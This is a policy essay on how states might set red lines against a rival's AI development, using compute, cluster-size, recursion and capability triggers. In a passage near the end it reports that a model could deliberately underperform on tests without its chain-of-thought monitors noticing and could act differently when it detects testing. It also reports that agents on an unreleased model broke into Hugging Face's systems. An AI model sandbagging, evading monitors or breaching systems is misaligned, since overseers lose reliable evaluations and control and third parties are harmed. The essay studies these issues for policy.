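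A second draft might read: "We will respond if AI systems choose, run and judge the research behind your next leading model faster than your staff can check it." This version permits AI-written code when people make the decisions, and a quarter of projects under real supervision. It covers the company whose staff approve everything without understanding it, but it still misses the small cluster until it produces a leading model.

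The second draft is closer to the danger but much less clear than the first. A rival could argue for months over what counts as checking, and the evidence would be internal records and employees' testimony. A government could issue the first draft as a simple public warning, but the second would need an annex with examples, and probably inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would not see this as fatal, since they expect states to begin with a somewhat ambiguous red line and refine it through talks, though the talks would have to make progress before the technology advanced.

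### Days, months or years of warning

Even a perfectly worded red line against recursion might leave rivals too little time to respond. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis says some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for rivals to identify and stop. He compares this to nuclear "breakout", in which a state moves quickly from permitted activity to a weapon. With AI, the permitted activity might be autonomous software development, and the weapon might be a cyberattack that disables a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja interpret the objection as assuming that a recursion would last days to weeks. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think would give rivals plenty of time.

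That reply is in some tension with an earlier part of their essay. To explain why a recursion is so dangerous, they write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting machine-speed research. The two statements are compatible if "shortly" means several months. But a faster recursion strengthens the case for the threat while leaving less time to carry it out.

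Much of the dispute comes down to two quantities: how far AI is from superintelligence when the recursion begins, and how much the recursion speeds up progress. The first can be expressed as the number of years that the remaining work would take at the ordinary pace. The warning margin is then:

warning margin = years of ordinary progress remaining ÷ average speed-up

Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on doing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month". The first would be a tenfold speed-up, the same as in the MAIM paper's illustration, and the second would be 120-fold.

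| Ordinary progress remaining | Warning margin at 10 times the ordinary pace | Warning margin at 120 times the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.4 months | 6 days |
| 5 years | 6 months | 15 days |
| 10 years | 12 months | 1 month |

The tenfold column fits Hendrycks and Khoja's "months to years", although it barely reaches a year. The other column fits the "days to weeks" that they attribute to their critic. Neither speed-up is a forecast, and the table doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the longer estimate holds only if the speed-up is fairly modest, superintelligence is still a long way off when the recursion starts, or both.

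A government can't use the whole margin, because it needs time to notice the crossing, confirm the report and decide. If that again took five months, then at ten times the ordinary pace it would have seven months left if ten years of ordinary progress remained, one month if five years remained, and none if two years remained. At 120 times the ordinary pace, it would be too late in all three cases.

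A state could respond faster by agreeing in advance on what evidence would be sufficient and what its first step would be. This might cut the five months to one, which would leave nearly six weeks even if only two years of ordinary progress remained. But a one-month response would allow very little time for the gradual escalation that MAIM relies on, and less time to discover that the evidence was wrong. At the higher speed, even a one-month response would use up the longest margin in the table. To have any chance of responding in time, the threatening state would have to act on signs that a recursion was about to start, which amounts to using an earlier red line.

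Another problem is that an accelerating recursion would look least impressive when there was most time to stop it. In the earlier example with r equal to 2, the software is only about two and a half times as efficient after five months, when this government finishes deliberating. Just over six months later, it is 32 times as efficient. Leaders who wanted proof of rapid progress before taking a serious risk would probably get it when little time was left to act.

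Abecassis also quotes a post by Hendrycks predicting that a recursion by thousands of AI systems would "likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Even a recursion that took months might be hard to discern, because a company might start one by giving more freedom to AI systems it already used, in data centres it already ran. Its electricity use might not change, and outsiders would have to learn from people or documents inside the company that the AI systems were making more of the decisions.

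One possible outward sign of fully automated research is that a company stops releasing its best models. A forecaster told Field and colleagues that if companies kept very advanced systems mostly for internal use, this would point to a fast takeoff. The sign is suggestive at best, because interviewees also gave reasons for holding models back that would apply even if people were still running the research. A company might be short of chips, or want to stop competitors from copying its work.

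Fully automated AI research may never have a recognisable starting date. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that people tend to imagine something that "one day somebody will try", but expected the change to be "much more gradual". A slow transition would give a rival government years of warning instead of weeks. But because human researchers would hand over one decision at a time, the government would struggle to name the month in which the company crossed the red line.

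## Training compute and cluster size as triggers

The main attraction of physical triggers is that a government can often see the buildings of a rival's AI company even when it can't see who makes the research decisions inside. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, only a few firms can make those chips, and the largest data centres can draw as much electricity as a city. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, because states that secured uranium could enforce rules about nuclear technology and limit its spread.

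Uranium enrichment is a clearer trigger than the possession of chips. Most power reactors run on fuel with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 percent, so high enrichment is itself evidence of a state's intentions. A chip used to train a dangerous model may be identical to one used to answer customers' questions. Proposals for a physical red line on AI therefore rely on quantity, either the amount of computation used to train one model or the number of chips in one place.

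### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). Someone who knows the model's design can estimate it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and about four more while the training software works out how to adjust it. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the parameters used are counted.

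An outsider rarely knows either number and has to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent utilisation, meaning the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

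A foreign government would be unsure of most numbers in that formula. The research organisation Epoch AI bases the estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* on satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80 percent of the time, they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the same margin applies to the number of chips, utilisation is between 30 and 50 percent, and the run lasted 60 to 120 days, the estimate ranges from about 1.1 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even that range assumes that the whole data centre worked on one model, but operators can divide a site among many jobs and users. If the developer used only a quarter of the chips, the low end would fall to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

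### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators already use training compute to decide which AI developers to regulate.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025 |
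| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations for a model, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences; 10^20 operations per second for a cluster | Reports to the federal government | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents, plus a published safety framework from large companies | In force since January 1, 2026 |
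| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | A published safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state laws may not last. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a proposal by two members of Congress for a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI. An order President Trump signed in December 2025 also aims to override state laws. Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* advises companies that the state laws remain enforceable until courts rule otherwise.

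Nobody wrote these thresholds to trigger action by one state against another. California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million. According to California Assembly staff's analysis of the bill, developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The safety framework is compulsory only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. That threshold sensibly spares small businesses, but it would also exempt a secret government laboratory, which would have no revenue.

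*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation, so lawmakers were not claiming that danger begins at the statute's 10^26 threshold. Setting a threshold too low is a more serious mistake for a state threatening sabotage than for a regulator, because the state may attack a harmless project, while the regulator makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

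The legal thresholds could still help a government choose a red line. Companies already keep records to show whether they have reached 10^26 operations, and a rival would at least understand the number.

### The falling cost of a given capability

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers find better algorithms and training data, because they can then produce the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that costs C today will cost this much after t years:

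C ÷ g^t

Estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. The 95 percent confidence interval was five to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement each year. The following table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall at different rates, including a sixfold yearly rate, slightly above that range.

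| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years at the threefold rate, a developer could use about one-ninth of the compute allowed by a 10^26 threshold and still build what the threshold was meant to prevent. At the sixfold rate, it could use about 1/36.

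The decline in compute needed to reach a given capability matters less for deterring a leading power than for keeping dangerous AI from everyone else. The first developer to reach a new capability usually has a great deal of hardware, and others catch up later with less. Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. MAIM is aimed at the first developer, who has strong reasons to use both better algorithms and more chips. But if that developer had made a large algorithmic advance in secret, its rivals would be relying on an outdated threshold.

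### GPT-5 and the compute that a threshold can miss

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each new generation of its GPT models with about 100 times the compute of the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that on the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

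The saving came from post-training, which refines a model after pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found better ways to use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training rewards the successful ones, to teach models to reason. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

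*Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces Epoch's data on notable models, puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25. On those estimates, GPT-4.5 is above the American legal threshold and GPT-5 is below it, although GPT-5 is better at many useful tasks, including coding. If a foreign government had extrapolated the old trend in early 2025 and set its red line at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 would not have crossed it.

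Epoch AI still expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It thought OpenAI had used a smaller model for GPT-5 because the new methods were immature and competitors were pressing it to release something. It also thought developers were scaling up reinforcement learning so fast that it would soon take up much of the training budget, ending the easy savings in compute. The case shows that capability can rise while training compute falls for one generation of models, which may be long enough to defeat a red line based on compute.

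A government could respond by counting more of a developer's compute. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's threshold includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. That would close the gap if a developer shifted compute from one stage to another. The right rule is less clear when a large model writes the training data for a smaller one. Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If it doesn't, a developer could keep its most capable model under the threshold by doing the compute-heavy work in another model.

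Leaving out experiments is a bigger omission, because a rival watching only final training runs would miss much of the work of finding a better method. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller.

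A threshold on training compute would also miss inference, the use of a model after training. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. The 9 × 10^25 operations that trained the 500-billion-parameter model above would be enough for it to produce about 90 trillion tokens. In an intelligence recursion, the AIs doing the research would think through inference, so the threshold would not count that work. Their successors would still need training, so the threshold might eventually stop the process. But one of the AIs' main tasks would be to make training more efficient, and if they succeeded, each new generation could stay below the threshold.

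### Counting chips or megawatts

A red line on the size of a data centre avoids some of these problems. It covers training, experiments and inference, and a rival can estimate a data centre's capacity without knowing what software it runs.

A trigger based on cluster size would also give more warning. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach 10^26 FLOP after 29 days, perhaps before a foreign government knew that the run had begun. Construction takes far longer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that the land for a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia was cleared in October 2023 and that the first building opened in June 2025. By August 2026, the site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for comparing sites.

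The American order of 2023 included a cluster threshold of this kind. It applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by a fast network, with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at the precision developers commonly used for training. In August 2024, the largest site in a table by Epoch AI had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By mid-June 2026, more than 20 sites in the table had at least 100,000, although some may not meet the order's networking condition. Most belonged to American companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, and one to China's Alibaba. If China had adopted the threshold as a red line in 2024, it would now have to attack a large part of the American technology industry or admit that it hadn't meant the threat.

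The largest sites are far above that threshold. As of November 2026, Epoch AI ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus first by power, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 comes second at 946, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents and could perform 10^26 operations in under three days at 40 percent utilisation.

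Which site is most worrying depends on whether sites are ranked by power or by computing capacity. New Carlisle leads by power, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. The gap between the two measures is greater when comparing sites in different countries. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work for each unit of electricity. Under an equal limit on megawatts, a site like Colossus 2 could have about two and a half times as much compute as one like Horinger, so China would have good reason to reject such a limit as a common standard.

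A limit in megawatts also weakens over time. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, power grows about fivefold in two years and computing capacity about 11-fold, so each megawatt would support about twice as much computing. A limit in operations per second avoids this problem, but the government must specify the type of arithmetic because a chip's speed depends on it. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply that one H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed with 16-bit numbers, on which the estimate of 100,000 above is based.

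A developer could also split its hardware among several sites. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one was big enough. Under a limit of 100,000 chips per site, a company could link four sites with 90,000 each. It could also use a smaller cluster for longer, since 50,000 chips running for 180 days do as much work as 100,000 running for 90.

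Any limit per site also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally groups buildings that have the same owner or operator and stand less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. This rule is reasonable for a database, but as a red line it would penalise a company for putting two unconnected buildings side by side and overlook two connected ones 15 kilometres apart.

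The owner of the chips may not be the one using them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns, and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, owns a site there that it is building for OpenAI. If that site crossed China's red line, Beijing would have to decide whether to threaten Washington, Abu Dhabi or both.

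### Drawing the line at chip production or concentration

Abecassis prefers to set triggers early, at chip fabrication and the concentration of chips. These triggers would give extra warning, and in his essay for MIRI he also presents them as a shift from deterring rivals during advanced AI development to preventing that development altogether.

A limit on the total number of chips a country may have across all its sites would remove the incentive to split a cluster, but it would require a fairly complete inventory of those chips. Epoch AI's database, which relies on public evidence, covers 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. An intelligence agency would have better sources, but it would also have to find the smaller sites, which are harder to spot and together hold a great deal of hardware.

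Chip factories are easier to count than data centres, and chip production is highly concentrated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Abecassis helped write, relies on both facts. It would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would enforce the limit by locating existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory and monitoring their use. A limit on production alone would not cover the chips that companies already have.

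A production limit would also affect the two main rivals differently. China makes relatively few advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The United States could therefore use ordinary deterrence, setting a limit well above China's present output to leave a wide margin for warning. China could not do the same, because American companies already buy enormous numbers of chips, largely from factories in Taiwan. Beijing would have to compel them to stop, and it would be threatening the territory over which the two powers are already most likely to fight.

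The biggest drawback of an early line is that ordinary commercial AI would cross it. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent earlier. A state that complied with Abecassis's red line would have to forgo much of that investment and the services it supports. A rival would comply only if the threatened punishment were worse than this loss and it believed that the threatening state was under the same limits. Otherwise, complying would leave it poorer and further behind.

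Abecassis asks why states haven't already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. Part of the answer may be that most chips aren't used for anything alarming. A government can restrict sales to a rival at moderate cost to itself, but it would have a much harder time justifying bombing a chip factory on the grounds that some of the chips might one day be used to train a superintelligence.

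### Revising thresholds on a schedule

States could agree in advance to lower the compute limit each year. If they expected efficiency to triple every year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would become 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If efficiency improved sixfold each year instead, the limit would be four times too high after two years. If it improved only 1.8-fold, the limit would be almost three times too low and would catch models weaker than those it was meant to stop.

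Legislators have preferred periodic review to a formula. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold as technology develops. According to the California Legislature's staff analysis, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise, starting in 2027, on redefining the law's scope. The draft treaty would also let its members change its limits. Review is more flexible than a formula, but in a deterrence relationship one side can't simply announce a new limit. If the limit is lowered after a rival has obeyed it, the rival will suspect that it will be lowered again.

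A limit that falls over time is easier to apply to training runs than to clusters. A lower limit on training can apply only to runs that start after a certain date, so the rival has nothing to undo. Lowering a limit on clusters can put existing data centres in violation even though they complied when they were built. The threatening state would then have to compel its rival to dismantle working facilities, or exempt them and leave the rival with most of the hardware that prompted the limit.

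Another option is a limit that rises with the industry, such as three times the computing capacity of the largest known commercial site. At the present rate of growth, the record takes about 11 months to triple, so a site at the limit would be nearly a year ahead of the trend. That would be unusual enough to justify demanding an explanation, and ordinary companies would rarely exceed the limit. But a developer that reached superintelligence while growing at the same pace as its competitors would never exceed it.

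## Dangerous capabilities as triggers

Governments fear what a rival's AI systems could do, and limits on chips and training compute are only proxies for that. GPT-5, for example, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, although its final training run probably used less compute. A red line based on capabilities would avoid that mismatch. It could cover any model able to shut down another country's power grid, regardless of how many chips its developer had needed.

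### Three critical capabilities instead of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues think three "critical capabilities" should guide policy: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. They reject AGI as a threshold because its definition varies and AI abilities are uneven. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". AI might automate large parts of the economy before it can fold clothes, so there is no clear point at which it becomes "general". A system that can't drive a car might not count as AGI but could still threaten national security.

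A red line at AGI would give a rival an easy excuse, because it could always point to something its model still did badly. A list of specific capabilities removes that excuse, but the threatening state has to choose the right ones in advance.

The appendix's list is a guide to AI policy in general, and Hendrycks doubts that every item on it would lead superpowers to sabotage each other's projects. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, he said that virology capabilities would not necessarily lead to sabotage. He compared biological weapons to a poor man's atom bomb, which is much more useful to a terrorist group than to a state that already has nuclear weapons. Superpowers therefore have a shared interest in keeping models with virology capabilities away from others.

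He thought "some form of cyber" might provoke sabotage. But he also said China could take down a power grid without much difficulty, and holds back because the United States would probably do the same in return. Rivals already tolerate each other's ability to do serious damage, and they deter its use rather than its possession. A somewhat better hacking model wouldn't change that. Possession would become intolerable if it allowed an attack so sudden and complete that the victim couldn't retaliate.

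That is why Hendrycks considers other military effects more destabilizing, such as AI exposing nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or making missile defence work. A state that could not retaliate could not deter an attack, so a state facing that loss would have to act before its rival had the capability.

How early a government would have to act depends on what its rival needs besides the AI. A missile defence would probably take years of testing and construction, much of it visible from space. The superpowers limited such defences by treaty in 1972, and a government could draw a similar red line today without knowing anything about the AI that designed the system. Tracking submarines might require new sensors, or only better analysis of data a navy already collects. A cyberweapon is software, and could be ready almost as soon as the model that writes it. The case for a red line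 on the model itself is therefore strongest for cyberattack, provided the attack would be severe enough to prevent retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "fog of war machine", meaning AI that generates elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions or capabilities. A rival that had one could falsify the evidence that any other red line depends on. They also expect some superweapons that nobody can foresee, and a government can't list those as red lines in advance.

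### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Some AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide what precautions to take. Each threshold combines a level of capability, a way of testing for it and a consequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

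On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

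OpenAI combined automated tests with assessments by experts. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence, so a rival couldn't reproduce it from a single published score.

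In the weeks before the designation, when OpenAI already thought that Astra might be Critical, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which AI agents running on another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began to release Astra on September 3, two days after the announcement, but planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

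A rival government could not simply adopt OpenAI's threshold as a red line, because the company uses it to decide when to add safeguards and continue. The rival would be threatening sabotage over a model that the developer considered safe enough to sell. It would also have to decide how certain it needed to be that a model had crossed the threshold. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model had reached the Critical level, and it took more than three weeks to confirm that the model had.

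OpenAI's definition also emphasises what a model can do alone, which may not be what a rival state most fears. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier revision, said the Critical threshold for cyberattack "sounds extremely high" and warned that AI might massively help human hackers before it could replace them. An intelligence agency has plenty of skilled hackers, and a model well below the Critical level could make them much more dangerous.

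Judgements about biological and chemical weapons leave similar room for disagreement. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic (June 2026) said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. A foreign government could accept all of Anthropic's evidence and conclude that the model had crossed that threshold.

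Outside testers might make the verdicts more believable. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that no outside body tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement and argues that OpenAI shouldn't certify itself. The same post lists a private firm and the American and British government AI testing institutes as outside testers for cyberattack. Their involvement is an improvement for a domestic regulator, but Beijing would hardly regard Washington and London as neutral. The definitions may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework.

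### China's reaction

Twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article about the dangers of AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He said they marked a point at which AI was greatly improving people's ability to find software flaws and develop malware, posing serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

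Chen named two models, neither of them Astra, and neither Stan nor Martin reports any red line or threatened response. According to La Nación's *China reacciona a los pedidos de frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, Chen also didn't mention existential risk or a need to slow AI development.

The article shows that a senior Chinese official already judges American AI partly by its capabilities, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's threshold mattered to Beijing. This is weak evidence that the threshold didn't matter, because Chen may have finished writing before September 1, and China may have reacted in private. A government also has little reason to announce a red line that its rival has just crossed. By then, China would have had to compel an American company to withdraw a product, rather than deter it from building one.

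Hendrycks and colleagues believe that mutual deterrence over AI is already the default. If that were true in a strong sense, an American company's announcement that its model, Astra, could break into well-protected systems would have been an obvious occasion for a warning. A weaker version of their claim could still be true, because Astra falls far short of giving its owner a strategic monopoly.

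China's foreign ministry also responded that week to American calls for an AI slowdown. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as warning against "threat narratives". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a day later he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". Martin reports that new Chinese guidance on AI governance treats loss of control as a core risk. If Beijing ever announces a red line, it could justify one about loss of control in language it already uses, but it has no public position on what score in a hacking test would be too high.

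### Why a rival would struggle to test for capabilities

Developers rarely build a model with only one dangerous capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's early tests found significant advances in both programming and cybersecurity. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the programmer intends to fix it or exploit it. A red line against models that are very good at hacking would therefore come close to forbidding the next generation of programming tools.

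The dangerous capabilities of a general-purpose model are also hard to list. Engineers who assess a nuclear reactor can usually specify in advance how it might fail. Jackson and colleagues explain that this doesn't hold for frontier AI, which has general abilities and works in open-ended environments. They recommend assessing the whole system, including its tools and the software around it, rather than the model alone. OpenAI similarly qualifies its description of Astra, saying the model can find and exploit flaws "with the right tools and access". A model might therefore cross a red line within days because somebody connected it to better software.

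Further training can have the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "capability overhang", in which people improve a model after its release until it can do much more than the original safety tests suggested. A state would therefore have to keep checking a rival's model after first verifying it.

Test results depend as well on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model succeeds at a complex attack in 1 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

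1 − 0.99^n

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts, testers who try 20 times have an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99 percent chance. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95 percent sure that the success rate was below 1 percent, and they would need to repeat this for every kind of attack that worried them. Even then, they might have missed instructions that would make the model succeed more often.

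A foreign government would usually have to test the public version of a model, which might refuse its requests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The more effective such safeguards are, the less an outsider learns about what the model could do for its owner without them. A government could steal the model to test it without safeguards, but it would then have the capability it objected to.

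Even full access might not be enough if the model or its developer were hiding something. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring. That is reassuring about Astra's ordinary behaviour but much less so for an inspector, because a developer trying to stay below a red line would have good reason to give the same instruction.

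A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its alignment tests, which measure whether the model behaves as intended. The same problem could affect capability tests if a model had learned to underperform on them. Results can also be wrong because of ordinary mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of medical tests 19 days after release because it had configured the original tests wrongly. If a government attacked a rival's AI project because of a similar error, it couldn't undo the attack when the results were corrected.

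The most capable models may not be available to outsiders. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the Hugging Face breach, and Astra was internal for weeks before customers could use it. Foreign governments learned of Astra's abilities because OpenAI chose to announce them. If governments began to treat such announcements as triggers for sabotage, companies would have a strong reason to stop making them or to interpret their own test results as less alarming. Governments would then lose some of the best public evidence for enforcing the red line.

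### Having a capability and deploying it

At the High level, OpenAI's rule restricts release, because outsiders can misuse the model once it is released. At the Critical level, having the model is itself dangerous enough to require safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) likewise focuses on the risks of developing and testing powerful models internally. The distinction between the danger of releasing a model and the danger of having one also matters between states.

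A publicly released model is often less frightening to a rival state than a secret one, because customers get a version with safeguards, while the owner's military might have one without them. A release can even narrow the gap between two countries. Martin describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group could do this without their government having its own equivalent of Claude.

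What counts as dangerous deployment depends on the capability. The following table is a judgement about what would worry a rival superpower most.

| Capability | Whom the rival would fear | The step after development that adds most to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level virology | Terrorists and small hostile states | The developer publishes the model, and anyone can remove its safeguards |
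| Sophisticated cyberattack | The owner's military and intelligence services | The government gets a version without safeguards and prepares to use it |
| Fully autonomous AI research | The developer, and perhaps the AI itself | The developer runs many copies on its own chips |
| Locating submarines and launchers, or missile defence | The owner's armed forces | The armed forces build or connect the necessary sensors and weapons |

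For virology capabilities, a government could reasonably draw its red line at the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published them. Waiting for release is much riskier when a model can do autonomous research, because the developer can start using it for research immediately without ever releasing it.

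A red line at deployment allows more harmless work than one at possession, and it lets the rival comply without deleting its best models. But it also gives less warning. A government that let its rival keep a devastating cyberweapon as long as nobody used it would be relying on ordinary deterrence against attack. For most cyber capabilities, this is probably the better policy, because retaliation still works and no one has to measure what a model can do.

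### Superintelligence as the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues consider superintelligence a more useful term than AGI. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks said that a superintelligence would far surpass the world's experts at weapons research, among other things. Other states would have good reason to fear it whatever its owner intended. He added that expecting it not to be destabilizing means betting that few important technological breakthroughs remain. A ban on superintelligence would also be easy to announce and would leave almost all existing commercial AI unaffected.

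But the objection to using AGI as a red line also applies to superintelligence. If dangerous capabilities can arrive before AI is good at everything people do, they can certainly arrive before it is vastly better than people at everything. A system that far surpassed every expert in cyberattack and submarine detection but was mediocre at running a business would not be superintelligence on a strict reading, so its owner could claim to have respected the red line.

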